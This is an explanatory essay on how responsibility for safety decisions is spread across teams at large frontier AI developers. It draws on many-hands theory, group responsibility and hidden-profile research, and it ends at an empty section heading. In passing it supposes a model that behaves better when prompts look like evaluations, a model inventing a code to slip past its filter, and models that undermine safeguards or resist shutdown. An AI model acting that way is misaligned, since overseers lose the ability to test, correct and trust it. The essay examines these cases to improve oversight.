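# Responsibility for safety decisions in very large AI development teams

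## How frontier AI development is divided among people and teams

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose AI system at or near the highest level of ability yet reached, and a frontier developer is a company that trains such models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known. Each employs thousands of people, and no one person sees all the work that goes into a model. One group gathers text for the model to learn from, while another, perhaps in a different country, tests whether the model could help a novice make a biological weapon. People at the company make many safety decisions, which are choices to start, continue, pause or restore work on a model, or to release it, in light of the harm it could do. How well they make these decisions depends partly on how the company divides the work, because the person who sees a danger often can't stop a release.

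By December 2025, twelve AI developers had published a safety framework, a policy on which risks the company tests for, what safeguards those risks call for and who decides. This count comes from *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The frameworks are a useful public guide to when in a model's life safety decisions are made, though all twelve allow for updates.

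### One model from pretraining to internal use

Work on a model starts with pretraining, in which a very large neural network learns to predict text and other material that data teams have collected and filtered. The Interconnects essay *Managing frontier model training organizations (or teams)* explains that a company carries out only a few large pretraining runs a year, and researchers have to fit their improvements into them. A small central group makes the final choices about the network's design and data. According to the essay, enlarging that group is close to impossible, whereas a company can easily add people who gather data or write tests.

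Safety decisions come up even at this stage. A data team chooses whether to leave out material such as papers on making viruses more contagious. Research leaders choose whether to begin a run much larger than the last one, and whether to stop it if a test partway through reveals a dangerous ability. METR compared twelve companies, and eight of them set conditions for halting development. OpenAI, for example, commits to safeguards during development once a model reaches the risk level it calls Critical, even if it does not plan to release the model.

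Pretraining produces a model that can continue a text but makes a poor assistant. Post-training teams correct this with example answers and reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good results. They can improve the model more or less continuously. Interconnects reports that at the larger developers, the people who work on reasoning often form a separate team, while others handle the model's character or the versions that outside programmers use. Post-training teams make small, frequent safety decisions about which requests the model should refuse, which behaviour to reward, and whether an oddity in a trial version warrants another round of training. An engineer may make several in a week without thinking of them as safety decisions.

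Evaluation teams measure what the model can do, and some of that work needs people from outside computing. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an earlier model, Anthropic ran trials of how much it helped novices with biology, tested whether it could automate steps towards acquiring a pathogen, and scored it on a public set of biology questions. Someone then has to judge whether the testers drew out the model's full ability and whether the result crosses a capability threshold, the level at which the company has promised stronger protection. METR found a commitment to drawing out full ability in seven of the twelve frameworks and a timetable for testing in nine.

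When a model crosses a threshold, safeguards teams add protections such as filters on requests and monitoring for misuse. They, or managers above them, decide whether the protections are good enough. At Amazon, the team that developed the model does this work. Security teams guard the weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, because anyone who steals them can remove the safeguards. Infrastructure engineers run the chips and the isolated environments in which their colleagues train and test models. Choosing which outside machines a test environment can reach is a safety decision when the environment contains a capable model. But it looks like a routine setting, and the engineer who chooses it may never have read the safety framework.

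Product staff and senior management become involved at release, and at some companies so does a committee that reviews the risks. Nine of the twelve companies set conditions for calling off a deployment, which they apply under commercial pressure. Google announced Gemini 3.5 Pro in May 2026 and promised to ship it in June, but missed that date and another in mid-July and was still testing the model in August, as Nolan reported in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (2026). One engineer there described working 60-hour weeks for a long time. Engineers blamed the delay on a late start on coding ability, so this is not an example of safety testing delaying a launch. But final evaluations and safeguards come late in the sequence, so a fixed release date leaves less time for them when earlier work overruns.

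Internal use usually begins before release. Staff use the new model on the company's own code and research, and someone has to decide which systems it may access, how closely to monitor it and, after an incident, when to restore its access. Rules that take effect at release do not cover these earlier decisions.

Internal use has also changed who sees the work. AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with tools and little supervision, now write most of the code at the leading developers. Kelly reported in *OpenAI says some researchers are blowing through $7,000 in AI tokens* (2026) that, according to OpenAI, its researchers use an average of about $600 worth of tokens a day (tokens are the units of text by which AI companies charge). Some use more than $7,000 worth, and OpenAI says its researchers are shipping more code than ever. When five engineers write a program together,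 each knows parts of it, but an agent's program may involve only the person who asked for it and perhaps one who checked it. Very few people therefore see a growing share of the work. Token spending measures use, however, and doesn't show how much of the output anyone has read closely.

Job adverts give a rough idea of how finely OpenAI divides its work. FirstIn's *OpenAI hiring trends* (2026), a third-party archive of adverts, listed 749 open positions across 33 teams in August 2026. The positions open longest included posts in safety training, alignment (the effort to make a model pursue what its developers intend), data acquisition, application security and power management. The archive covers only teams that were hiring, so the actual number of teams could well be higher.

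### Company, project and working team

"Team size" can mean the whole company, everyone who contributes to one model, or the handful of people who work together every day. These groups differ enormously in size and affect safety in very different ways.

Company size is the easiest information to find, though the figures vary in quality. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026) takes Anthropic's figure from the company's registration filing for a share sale. OpenAI's figure comes from two people who described its hiring plans to the Financial Times, as summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI plans to nearly double its workforce by 2026*. Reuters could not immediately verify it, according to Republic World's *OpenAI to Nearly Double Workforce To 8,000 By End-2026* (2026). Revelio Labs' *How many employees work at DeepMind?* (2026) gives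 an outside estimate for Google DeepMind that is well below another figure in circulation. The data firm Zeki produced the growth rates and shared them with Nolan for *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (2026).

| Developer | Employees | Yearly growth in research and engineering staff |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 4,500 in March 2026, with a plan for 8,000 by the end of the year | about 97% |
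| Anthropic | about 5,300 on 30 September 2026, up from about 940 at the end of 2024 | 152% |
| Google DeepMind | about 4,000 in March 2026 (Revelio Labs); about 6,000 in 2025 by another count | 27% |

Many of these people sell models, write contracts or help customers with installation, and do not develop the models themselves. Zeki counted 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering roles at ten companies, an average of roughly 2,000 each. The count excludes managers and relies on public information, so it may miss some staff.

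Project size is harder to measure, because people join and leave a model's development at different stages. A small and unusually open project, Tülu 3 from the research institute Ai2, gives a lower bound. It covered only post-training and started from base models that Meta had already trained. According to Interconnects, more than 20 authors worked on it from mid-July to 21 November 2024 and evaluated about 1,000 versions of the model. They targeted about ten evaluations, while frontier laboratories target hundreds. A frontier project also includes pretraining, safeguards, security and a product launch.

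According to Interconnects, the core language-modelling teams at the most effective developers stay small while the companies around them grow, and a small team can still meet in one room. The National Academies' *The Science and Practice of Team Science* (2025), a review of research on scientific collaboration, distinguishes a project team from a multiteam system, a larger arrangement of several teams such as those inside a research centre. It also separates taskwork, such as designing an experiment, from teamwork, which includes explaining complex ideas and knowing what one's teammates are expert in. A frontier developer is a multiteam system, and it can be superb at the taskwork of training a model while its teams know little about one another's work.

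What information passes between small teams therefore matters more for safety than a headcount of 5,000, which is not in itself a problem. The Interconnects essay advises avoiding silos but letting teams grow apart wherever they do not need to design things jointly. That seems sensible for building a good model, but it carries a safety risk because someone has to judge in advance which teams do not need to talk, and a hazard may come from an interaction that nobody expected. For example, a data team and a post-training team can each make a choice that is harmless alone, but the two choices together can make the model behave badly. Small teams do have an advantage, since in a group of eight everyone can see who is dealing with a problem and who is not.

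Fast growth makes it harder to work across teams. Anthropic's two headcounts imply that at least four in five of its employees in September 2026 had joined within the previous 21 months. People that new may know their own jobs well but not know whom to contact about a strange result in someone else's work. Reorganisations have a similar effect on long-serving staff. In August 2026 Demis Hassabis stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind, and day-to-day control passed from London to Koray Kavukcuoglu in California, who reports directly to Google's chief executive. Engineers told Nolan that power was shifting to California, which Google disputed. Either way, staff with concerns about a model had a new chain of command.

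### Noticing, owning and escalating

A safety concern is an observation or judgement, by a person or a monitoring system, that something may cause harm. Before a concern can change a decision, someone must notice the problem, someone must take responsibility for it, and often someone must escalate it.

Noticing means recognising that an observation matters for safety, not just having access to the data. Owning means having the duty to make sure the problem is addressed, which is one of several senses of "responsibility". Escalating means passing the concern to people with more authority or wider knowledge.

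A safety problem can go unaddressed because nobody notices it, nobody takes responsibility for it, or nobody escalates it, and each failure needs a different remedy. Suppose that a model under test behaves better whenever a prompt looks like an evaluation. If the logs show this but nobody reads them, the problem goes unnoticed, and a better reporting channel won't help. If people in evaluation, post-training and safeguards all read the logs and discuss them, but each group assumes another is handling the problem, then nobody owns it. If the evaluation lead takes it on, investigates and writes a careful memo, but never sends it to the people about to approve the release, the lead has failed only to escalate it. Better monitoring software would not fix that failure, because the problem had already been noticed.

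All three steps can also succeed without changing the decision. In April 2026 Google agreed to let the US Department of Defense use Gemini models on classified networks for any lawful government purpose. More than 580 employees, including senior DeepMind researchers, signed an open letter urging Google's chief executive to reconsider, citing autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Nolan recounts that Alex Turner, of DeepMind's AI safety team, resigned in June after months of unsuccessful internal advocacy, including an attempt to win over the chief scientist, Jeff Dean. It is hard to tell from outside whether the concern never got a proper hearing or whether people with the authority to decide heard it and disagreed. Only a record of who considered the objection and why they rejected it could settle that.

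### Limits of the evidence

Companies publish little about their internal organisation. Interconnects calls the structure of training teams "a closely guarded secret", and its account relies partly on off-the-record talks with laboratory leaders, who see the company from a senior position. METR compared written commitments, which don't show what staff do just before a launch. Nolan summarises Financial Times reporting that DeepMind introduced stricter internal review and a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers, and that researchers found it harder to publish work that could expose weaknesses in products. DeepMind said at the time that it remained committed to publishing research.

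The larger gap in the evidence is whether team size affects safety. No published study appears to have varied the size of a team at a frontier developer and then measured safety. Such a study would be difficult because a company would have to give comparable models to teams of different sizes and then wait for failures that may be rare. Comparing companies would not isolate the effect of size. Anthropic and Google DeepMind, for example, differ in ownership, location and growth rate as well as headcount, and any of these could explain a difference in their safety records.

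Most evidence about size and safety therefore comes from other settings, such as laboratory experiments on small groups and inquiries into engineering disasters. Even the National Academies committee, which studied scientific teams, filled gaps in its literature with studies from business and health care. Such evidence can show that a mechanism exists, for example that people act less readily when others could act too. It is much less useful for judging how strong the mechanism is in a company of 5,300 people, most of whom joined in the past two years and many of whom now hand much of their work to machines.

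## What it means to be responsible when thousands contribute

Suppose that a frontier developer has a new model ready for release. Its safety framework allows release only if both the tests for dangerous abilities and the safeguards are adequate. A data engineer has kept a large collection of chemistry papers in the training data. The evaluation lead, short of time, has tested only in English whether the model would help someone make a toxic gas, and mentions this limit in an appendix to a long report. A programme manager condenses the report into one page and describes the tests as complete. The safeguards lead tunes a filter on the evaluation team's English examples. A release committee of three reads the summary and approves the release. A month later, a man questions the model in another language, makes the gas and injures forty people.

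The case is fictional. Who is responsible for the injuries depends on what "responsible" means, and people arguing about a failed release often use the word in different senses without noticing.

### Four senses of responsibility

The widest sense of responsibility is causal contribution, which means that something a person did, or failed to do, helped bring about a harm. Everyone in the story qualifies, and so do the engineers who kept the chips running. *Designing Responsibility* (Thompson, 2017) distinguishes being one of many causes from being the cause that people single out afterwards. Singling someone out also requires a judgement about what we expect of a person in that position. We'd pick the evaluation lead over the chip engineers because testing was the evaluation lead's job.

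The evaluation lead has a role responsibility for testing, which is a duty to see that it is done. The lead has this duty before any test begins, and would have it even if nobody ever came to harm. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart distinguished role responsibility from causal, legal and moral responsibility. Ryan, Porter and colleagues (2024) follow him in *What's my role?*, using the idea to map who must do what when a company builds a safety-critical system with AI in it.

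The political scientist Mark Bovens describes accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum, such as a board, a court or a regulator. The actor has a duty to explain and answer for a decision, and the forum can question the actor, pass judgement and perhaps impose a penalty. Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022), in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, draw four questions from this account: who is accountable, for what, to whom, and under which circumstances. The chief executive in the story may have to answer to the board for the release without having seen a test result. A safety framework that names a release committee, but nobody to whom the committee must explain its decisions, leaves the third question unanswered.

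Blame is the judgement that someone did wrong and deserves criticism for it. It often goes together with legal liability, but a court can order a company to pay for what an employee did even if nobody in management was at fault.

When a leader announces "I take full responsibility", it is usually a gesture at accountability rather than an acceptance of blame. Thompson (2014) writes in *Responsibility for Failures of Government* that leaders who say it typically suffer few consequences, at least in politics, and that the search for other responsible people often stops there. Volkswagen's chief executive, Martin Winterkorn, did lose his job over the company's cheating on emissions tests in 2015. But as Quartz's *When a company does something wrong* recounts, he accepted responsibility while denying wrongdoing, which left open who had done wrong.

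### The problem of many hands

In a large organisation it can be hard to find anyone who deserves the blame at all. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), which dealt with governments. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum carried the problem into computing in 1996. Their work suggests an argument with two premises and a conclusion:

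1. A person deserves blame for a harm only if they knew of the danger or should have known, had the power to do something about it, and had a duty to do so.
2. In a large organisation the knowledge, the power and the duty can belong to different people, so that nobody has all three.
3. A serious harm can therefore come out of an organisation without anyone in it deserving blame.

The fictional release seems to fit. The evaluation lead knew that the tests covered only English but could not postpone the launch. The committee, which could, had read that the tests were complete. Suppose a translator on the product team had noticed the model answering chemistry questions more freely in other languages. The translator could have written to the committee, but their job was to check grammar. The lead, the committee and the translator each did roughly what the company asked.

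Nissenbaum argued that the most visible causes of a mishap often lie far from the people who made the decisions. She found this at several levels of a computer system. No single person in a software company makes all the development decisions. Different groups write different modules, and the finished program depends on hardware and other programs that may themselves be faulty. A failure can arise at any of these levels or between them.

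The argument is about who deserves blame, and it would hold even if every employee were eager to act. It therefore differs from diffusion of responsibility, a psychological effect in which people feel less obliged to act because others could.

### How far individual blame can reach

Thompson, who posed the problem, argued that organisations excuse their members too easily. He preferred to ask what each person caused, knew and could have done, and he rejected the familiar alternatives of blaming the person at the top for everything or blaming all members together.

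In Thompson's view, ignorance excuses someone only if it was neither deliberate nor negligent. Executives who did not foresee a subordinate's particular mistake are still not excused if mistakes of that kind were likely, and any competent manager knows that people cut corners when they are rushing to finish. The members of the release committee did not know what the tests left out, but they knew that rushed tests leave things out and they could have asked, so their ignorance is a poor excuse.

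Power is also more widespread than it looks. People who say they had no choice usually mean they disliked the choices they had. The evaluation lead couldn't stop the release but could have put "English only" at the top of the report, and the programme manager could have repeated it in the summary.

A related excuse is that someone else would have done the same. Thompson points out that if this excuses one person, it excuses each of the others, until nobody is responsible. If all three members of a committee vote for release and two votes are enough, each can truthfully say that the release would have gone ahead without their vote. If responsibility required making a difference, none of the three would be responsible. Philosophers of law use a better test, under which an act counts as a cause if it is a necessary part of some set of conditions sufficient for the result. The first and second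 members' votes are sufficient together, but the second member's vote is not sufficient alone, so the first member's vote counts as a cause. The same reasoning applies to the other two votes.

The premise about duty is harder to dismiss, because duties depend partly on how a company defines its jobs. *Principles to Practices for Responsible AI* (Schiff, Rakova and colleagues, 2020) describes how gaps in responsibility can arise inside companies that build AI. Engineers may see their duty as the quality of one product and expect managers or legal staff to consider wider harm. Managers may see theirs as revenue, while ethicists asked to consider harm may have only an advisory role, "without real say". This explanation draws on earlier literature, and the paper does not measure how common such gaps are.

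Bovens, in *The Quest for Responsibility* (1998), compared four models of who should answer when an organisation fails. In the corporate model, the organisation answers as if it were a person. In the hierarchical model, those at the top bear all the responsibility, and in the collective model, every member is liable for everything. In the individual model, which Bovens thought the most promising, people answer for their own conduct. In the toxic gas case, the hierarchical model would put the blame on a chief executive who may have known nothing, and the collective model would make the data engineer as responsible as the programme manager who left out the crucial limitation. The individual model avoids both results. Under it, the translator also has some duty, because being responsible only for grammar is a weak excuse for someone who saw a danger to strangers and could have reported it in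 five minutes.

It helps to specify what someone is being blamed for. Nobody else in the story is to blame for the forty injuries in the way that the man who made the gas is. But the programme manager may be fully to blame for a misleading summary, and the committee for not asking an obvious question. Thompson draws the same distinction in discussing the Deepwater Horizon disaster of 2010, in which an oil rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico and killed 11 workers. No individual can be said to have caused all the environmental damage, but specific people did skip specific precautions. Thompson also reports, from the national commission's inquiry, that many individuals had the authority and knowledge to change the practices behind the errors, so knowledge and power were less scattered there than the many-hands argument assumes. However, Thompson offers his cases as sketches, and they cannot establish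 how often this is so.

Even so, he concedes that after everyone has received their share of blame, the harm may still be far greater than all the individual faults combined. The philosophers Ibo van de Poel, Lambèr Royakkers and Sjoerd Zwart focus on this gap in their book *Moral Responsibility and the Problem of Many Hands* (2015). For them, the problem arises when a group is responsible for an outcome but none of its members is. They also consider duties that have not yet been assigned to anyone, which matters more to a developer than finding who is to blame. If the company had assigned someone to check which languages the tests covered, it might have prevented the harm, and someone would at least have been answerable for the omission.

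Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, call conclusions that no individual is to blame "too quick" and attribute them mainly to how philosophers look for responsible individuals. The dispute is about how strict the tests for causation and knowledge should be. Under a strict test, nobody in the fictional company is to blame, whereas under Thompson's tests at least four people are partly to blame, each for something smaller than the injuries.

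Thompson's remedy for the remainder is to appoint people whose only job is to watch how the organisation divides up decisions and to recommend changes. They need to be independent of the people they oversee and know the work closely. He admits that these needs conflict, because the best information comes from friends inside the organisation. The remedy also adds more people, though with more precise duties.

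Responsibility also depends on honest investigation. Thompson criticises the commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001 for declining to judge individuals. Its report stated that "information was not shared", so reformers could not tell whose job to redesign. Safety engineers have reason to be wary of naming people, and Ryan and colleagues defend a "just culture" in which staff report incidents without fear of blame. The two positions are compatible if investigators record who decided what and leave punishment aside, since Thompson wants the names chiefly as a guide to redesign. But an employee named in an incident report may not trust that punishment won't follow.

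### Holding the company itself responsible

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit instead assign the remainder to the organisation. List (2019), in *Group Responsibility*, gives three conditions for being fit to be held responsible. The candidate must be able to make judgements about right and wrong and act on them, have access to the information needed to make those judgements, and have control over its choices. A crowd that stampedes by accident meets none of these conditions, but a company can meet all three because it has procedures for forming a view of the facts, setting goals and choosing between courses of action. List adds that social scientists can't explain what firms do without treating them as agents, which is some reason to think they are agents.

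One of List's examples is the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that sank in 1987, killing almost two hundred people. The official inquiry found sloppiness throughout the company that ran it, but the courts found no individual whose legal responsibility matched the disaster. If the company was an agent, then the company itself was the culprit. List cautions that the discomfort of having nobody to blame does not prove that companies are agents, since there may be some harms for which nobody is fully responsible.

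The stronger part of the case is that a company's judgement can differ from those of its members. In the release committee example, the members might instead disagree. A thinks both the tests and the safeguards are adequate, B doubts only the safeguards, and C doubts only the tests.

| Member | Tests adequate? | Safeguards adequate? | Release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | No |
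| C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the committee votes on each condition and then applies the safety framework, it finds both the tests and the safeguards adequate, each by two votes to one, and releases the model. If the members vote directly on release, two of the three vote against it. Their views are the same in both cases and nobody has made a mistake in logic, so the outcome depends only on which question the chair puts to the vote.

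List's own version, about three judges and a breach of contract, uses three conditions, so the group can reach a conclusion that every member rejects. If the release rule also required the company to have secured the model against theft, and each member doubted a different one of the three conditions, every condition would pass by two votes to one even though all three members privately opposed release. Any group that decides democratically and wants consistent views on connected questions must sometimes depart from the majority view on one of them.

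The company's decision therefore can't always be treated as the sum of its members' decisions. In the two-condition case, only A favoured release, and A's votes weren't enough to bring it about. B and C answered honestly, and their answers helped release a model they thought was unsafe to release. List concludes that the decision belongs to the company.

But some responsibility in the example can still be traced to individuals. Someone chose the voting procedure, and B and C could have objected when they saw where it led. A company could ask members to vote on release as well as on each condition, and hold back the model whenever the results conflict. The example shows that such a conflict is possible, but not how often it happens. Real committees talk before they vote, and in many companies one executive decides.

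The obvious objection to corporate responsibility is that it lets individuals, such as the programme manager, avoid blame. Thompson adds that holding only the organisation responsible treats all its members as equally guilty or equally innocent, which weakens everyone's incentive to take care. Penalties on the company also still affect people, since a fine on a developer with 5,300 employees falls on shareholders and staff who mostly had nothing to do with the release.

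List replies that a company's responsibility does not cancel anyone else's. The managers and officials who carried out a decision may share that responsibility, as may the directors, owners or regulators who authorised it and the people who designed the organisation. Thompson accepts fining companies and objects only to stopping there. He thinks the debate over whether a company is a moral agent matters little in practice, since a court can fine it either way. The two are closer than their theories suggest, and for the fictional developer both would support penalising the company and also looking for individual faults. List goes further and proposes that the law license powerful organisations to operate in high-stakes settings only if they can show procedures that make them fit to be held responsible.

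### Papers with thousands of authors

The view that every contributor should answer for the whole is hard to apply to some scientific papers. In 2015 ATLAS and CMS, the teams that run two large detectors at the CERN laboratory near Geneva, published a joint measurement of the Higgs boson's mass in a paper with 5,154 authors.

The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose rules many medical journals follow, expects every author to have contributed substantially to the work, helped to draft or critically revise the article, approved the final version and agreed to be accountable for all aspects of the work. A short article with 5,154 authors could not realistically meet the drafting and revision requirement. Physicists work under looser rules. Under the American Physical Society's 2002 guidelines, some co-authors are accountable for the entire paper, while others may be accountable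 mainly for their own limited contributions.

No one can vouch for all of such a paper from personal knowledge. An expert on the detector's magnets can't also have checked the statistics and the millions of lines of software. But a physicist who doesn't understand the magnets can still meet the medical editors' rule, because being accountable for all aspects of the work means making sure that someone investigates and resolves any question about it. Under the rule, authors should also be able to say which colleagues are responsible for which parts.

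A release committee at a frontier developer is in a similar position. Its members can't check every dataset, but they can insist that someone is responsible for each part and that someone else has checked how the parts fit together. In the toxic gas case, the evaluation lead was responsible for the tests and the safeguards lead for the filter, but nobody was responsible for checking whether the filter covered what the tests had missed. The physicists can also check results from ATLAS and CMS against each other because separate teams built them, whereas a company with one flagship model has no independently built second model to compare it with.

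### When nobody could foresee what the machine would do

The phrase "responsibility gap" often refers to a different problem. The philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced it in 2004, and Krook (2026) summarises his argument in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*. Manufacturers normally answer for defects in their products, but a machine that learns may behave in ways its manufacturer could neither predict nor control, and it seems unfair to blame the manufacturer for that. Society must then either ban such machines or accept that nobody is responsible for some of what they do.

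A gap of this kind comes from the machine's unpredictability, so it could open even in a one-person company. The problem of many hands can arise without a machine that learns, as in building a bridge. A large AI developer may face both problems at once, and they need different remedies. Clearer job descriptions would have helped in the toxic gas case, because someone knew about the untested languages. They would have helped much less if the tests and the filter had covered every language and the model had then invented a code that got past the filter.

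Krook argues that developers cannot be responsible for what they cannot predict, although he would still hold them legally liable for some harms regardless of fault. Thompson's treatment of ignorance suggests that this concedes too much. A developer may be unable to predict the exact code the model invents and still know that models sometimes get round their safeguards. Singhal (2026), in *The Conscience Fallacy*, notes that OpenAI's framework lists a model's ability to undermine its safeguards as a subject for research, and that Google DeepMind's covers models that might interfere with people trying to direct or shut them down. A company that has published a warning about a kind of failure can hardly claim to be surprised when it happens. There is a real responsibility gap only where the kind of behaviour was new, as well as the instance.

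Blame can also fall on the wrong person. Ryan and colleagues describe the human operator of an AI system as a possible "liability sink", someone who absorbs blame for outputs they did not create and may not understand. An engineer who approves thousands of lines of code written by an AI agent risks becoming one, because the approval is in their name and the people who trained the agent, chose its permissions and set the deadline are less visible.

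### Many hands inside one model

Cooper and colleagues, including Nissenbaum, revisited her argument twenty-five years later to see how it applied to machine learning, and found that the problem had grown. Harm can begin at any stage, from choosing the data to monitoring a released model. A bias in the data may grow when a later team picks the "best" version by a measure that hides it, and even the random numbers that start a training run can affect the result. Because the stages repeat, there may be no clear handover where one team's responsibility ends.

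Developers also build on models and software from other organisations, each with many contributors of its own. If a general-purpose model causes harm in a specialised use, its maker may be at fault for not stating its limits, or its user for not checking them. Cooper and colleagues nevertheless regard tracing such harm as a technical challenge that people can meet. Nissenbaum's other barriers to accountability make it harder, including the habits of excusing faults as inevitable "bugs" and blaming the computer. Machine learning makes the "bugs" excuse more plausible because a statistical model is bound to make some errors.

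Singhal argues that a trained model makes the problem worse because its many hands are "folded into a single artifact". The people who produced its data, ranked its answers and wrote its guiding principles all shaped its behaviour, while others set the thresholds that determine which safeguards surround it. In an ordinary institution, several people may review a serious decision and catch each other's mistakes. Training merges much of that human judgement into one set of weights, so a flaw in a ranking guideline reaches every copy of the model at once unless a later check stops it. People also see only the model when it fails, and report that it has "gone rogue".

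Singhal's argument is conceptual and draws on sociology and existing policy documents rather than a study of incidents. Its account of concentration is persuasive. With ordinary software, an investigator can often trace a fault to a particular line and see who wrote it. A model's weights don't show whose work caused a fault, so the developer has to keep a separate record of its decisions about data and training.

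The argument is less helpful in deciding where to stop tracing responsibility. Millions of people wrote the text a model learned from, so they helped cause what it does, but almost none of them had any duty concerning its release or any power over it. Singhal accepts that people and institutions should be held responsible according to their knowledge, authority and ability to intervene, which would single out much the same people as Thompson's criteria.

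Singhal also proposes that incident reports should record who made the decisions, as well as what the model did. In the toxic gas case, a report on the model alone would state that it answered a dangerous question in a language its filter did not cover, and the company would extend the filter. A report that included the decisions would also identify who limited the tests to English, who removed that fact from the summary, and who set the date that left no time for more tests.

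## Specialization and who is able to notice a hazard

In the toxic gas case, the evaluation lead knew that the tests covered only English. Sometimes nobody knows that there is a gap, because each team has only part of the information. Suppose that a safeguards team runs a filter that checks only the first 50,000 words of a conversation, which was more than enough when the team built it. The product team is about to let conversations run to 500,000 words. An evaluation team has noticed that the model refuses fewer dangerous requests late in a long conversation, but has filed this as a minor fault because few conversations get that long. Together, these facts mean that a user who continued a conversation long enough could get dangerous answers that no filter checks.

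The company has all the information needed to foresee this hazard, but no single employee can foresee it, even though they may all be careful, honest and good at their jobs. The sociologist Diane Vaughan uses the term "structural secrecy" for cases where an organisation unintentionally hides information from its own members.

### Why teams know so little of each other's work

Specialists in a very large team can't fill the gaps in their knowledge by all telling each other what they are doing, because there are too many pairs of people. A group of n people contains n(n−1)/2 pairs, so seven people make 21 pairs and 3,000 people make 4,498,500. If every pair in the larger group talked for five minutes a month, each person would spend about 250 hours a month talking, which is more than a full-time job.

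Companies avoid needing so much communication by dividing people into teams that can work mostly on their own. If the 3,000 people form 375 teams of eight, there are 10,500 pairs inside the teams. One link between every two teams adds 70,125 more connections. The total is less than 2% of the original number, and it is lower still in most companies because most teams have no regular contact with each other.

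Programmers have designed software on the same principle since the 1970s. They split a large program into modules, and someone who uses a module needs to know what goes in and what comes out, but not how it works. The computer scientist David Parnas recommended this approach in 1972 and called it "information hiding." *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain* (Widder and Nafus, 2022) reviews studies of whether it works and finds mixed results. Modular software may need fewer repairs and be easier to fix, but too many small modules can cause errors, which some researchers blame on the connections between modules.

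Teams save time this way because they know less about each other's work. The product team in the example knew that the filter took in a conversation and returned a warning. The 50,000-word limit was an internal detail of the filter, and modules are designed to hide such details.

### Three facts among sixty teams

Suppose the developer has 60 teams and the three facts belong to three different ones. Each week, ten teams chosen at random meet to discuss safety. The chance that all three of the relevant teams are there is

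(10 × 9 × 8) / (60 × 59 × 58) ≈ 0.35%.

At that rate the company would wait five and a half years, on average, for a meeting that included all three relevant teams. Even a meeting of 30 teams, half the company, would include all three only about 12% of the time. A hazard that depended on two facts would be easier to catch, because a meeting of ten teams would include both relevant teams about 2.5% of the time.

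The random meeting is a fair model for hazards that nobody has thought of, although in real meetings a good manager invites the teams whose work seems related.

### Facts that only one person brings to a meeting

Even when the right people take part in a decision, groups are bad at using what only one member knows. The classic experiment is in Stasser and Titus's (1985) *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*. Groups of four students chose between three imaginary candidates for student body president. Candidate A was the best, with eight good points and four bad ones, while B and C each had four good and four bad. The remaining points were neutral.

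In some groups every member read all the information. In others Stasser and Titus divided it so that the group still had all of it but each member got a misleading part. In one version, each member read only two of A's good points but all four of A's bad points, and all four of B's good points but only one of B's bad points. B therefore looked better to each member, although they could have worked out by talking that A was better. Psychologists call this arrangement a hidden profile.

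According to Collins's summary in *Group deliberation*, 83% of groups chose A when all members had full information. When members had to combine the information themselves, they rarely did. Discussion tended to reinforce the distorted view they already had.

Stasser and Titus explain this partly by people's habit of arguing for what they already prefer, and partly by probability. Suppose each member of a group of four has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact they know. A fact known to all four comes up about 76% of the time (1 − 0.7⁴), but a fact known to only one comes up 30% of the time. In a group of ten, the chance that a fact known to everyone comes up rises to 97%, while the chance for a fact known to one person stays at 30%. If the three teams with the facts about the filter did meet, and each had a 30% chance of mentioning its own, all three facts would come up less than 3% of the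 time.

Later research has largely confirmed the problem. Lu, Yuan and McLeod (2012) combined 65 studies of more than 3,000 groups in their meta-analysis, *Twenty-Five Years of Hidden Profiles in Group Decision Making*. Groups with a hidden profile were eight times less likely to find the best answer than groups whose members all had full information. They also mentioned far more facts that everyone already knew than facts only some members knew. Talking through a computer rather than face to face made no difference.

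Spending longer on facts everyone already knows doesn't improve a group's decision. Winquist and Larson (1998), in *Information pooling*, asked groups of three to work out which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. The groups spent more of their discussion on what they all knew, but only the amount of unshared information they discussed affected the quality of their decisions. A release meeting can therefore feel thorough because everyone has gone over the headline test scores, even though nobody has learned anything new.

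In *The Impact of Group Size on the Discovery of Hidden Profiles*, Tausczik and Huang studied online discussions with up to 32 participants and found that people in medium-sized groups did best. Larger groups shared more facts but had more trouble clearing up misunderstandings.

These experiments mostly involved small groups with no expertise and little at stake, so the eightfold difference should not be applied to a release committee, whose members have official specialities and written reports. But the experimenters also made the task easier by ensuring that every necessary fact was known to someone in the group.

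### Knowing who knows what

People can make up for what they don't know by knowing whom to ask. In 1985, the psychologist Daniel Wegner introduced the term transactive memory for a group's shared store of knowledge, including its members' knowledge of who is expert in what. He began with couples. If one partner remembers the bills and the other remembers the birthdays, neither has to remember both, as long as each knows what the other keeps track of.

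Liang, Moreland and Argote (1995) tested the idea by teaching people to assemble a radio and later having them build one in groups of three. Groups that had trained together remembered more of the procedure and made fewer mistakes than groups whose members had trained separately. Moreland and Myaskovsky (2000) found that separately trained groups could do about as well if experimenters told the members what each of them was good at. That is encouraging for a big company, which can keep a good directory of what its people are good at even though it can't train everyone together.

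Familiarity also helps with hidden profiles. In *Group composition and decision making*, Gruenfeld, Mannix and Neale gave groups of three a crime to solve. When everyone had the same clues, groups of strangers did best. When each member had clues the others lacked, groups in which at least two members knew each other were more likely to name the right suspect.

The 2025 National Academies committee concluded that transactive memory (team members' knowledge of who knows what) is closely linked to whether teams achieve their aims, as are cohesion and a shared understanding of the work. At a frontier developer, though, rapid hiring and reorganisation soon make what people know about their colleagues' expertise out of date.

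Even an up-to-date directory helps only when people think to consult it. The evaluation team in the filter example could easily have found out who ran the filter, but it had no reason to look.

### What large groups gain

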